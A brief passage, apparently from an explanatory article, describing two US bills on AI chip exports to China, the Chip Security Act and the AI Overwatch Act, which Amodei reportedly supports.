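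Congress could make such a trade easier or harder, and Amodei supports bills that would do each. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced, would require exported chips to report their location, which would help inspectors. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, so a president could no longer promise them on his own authority.
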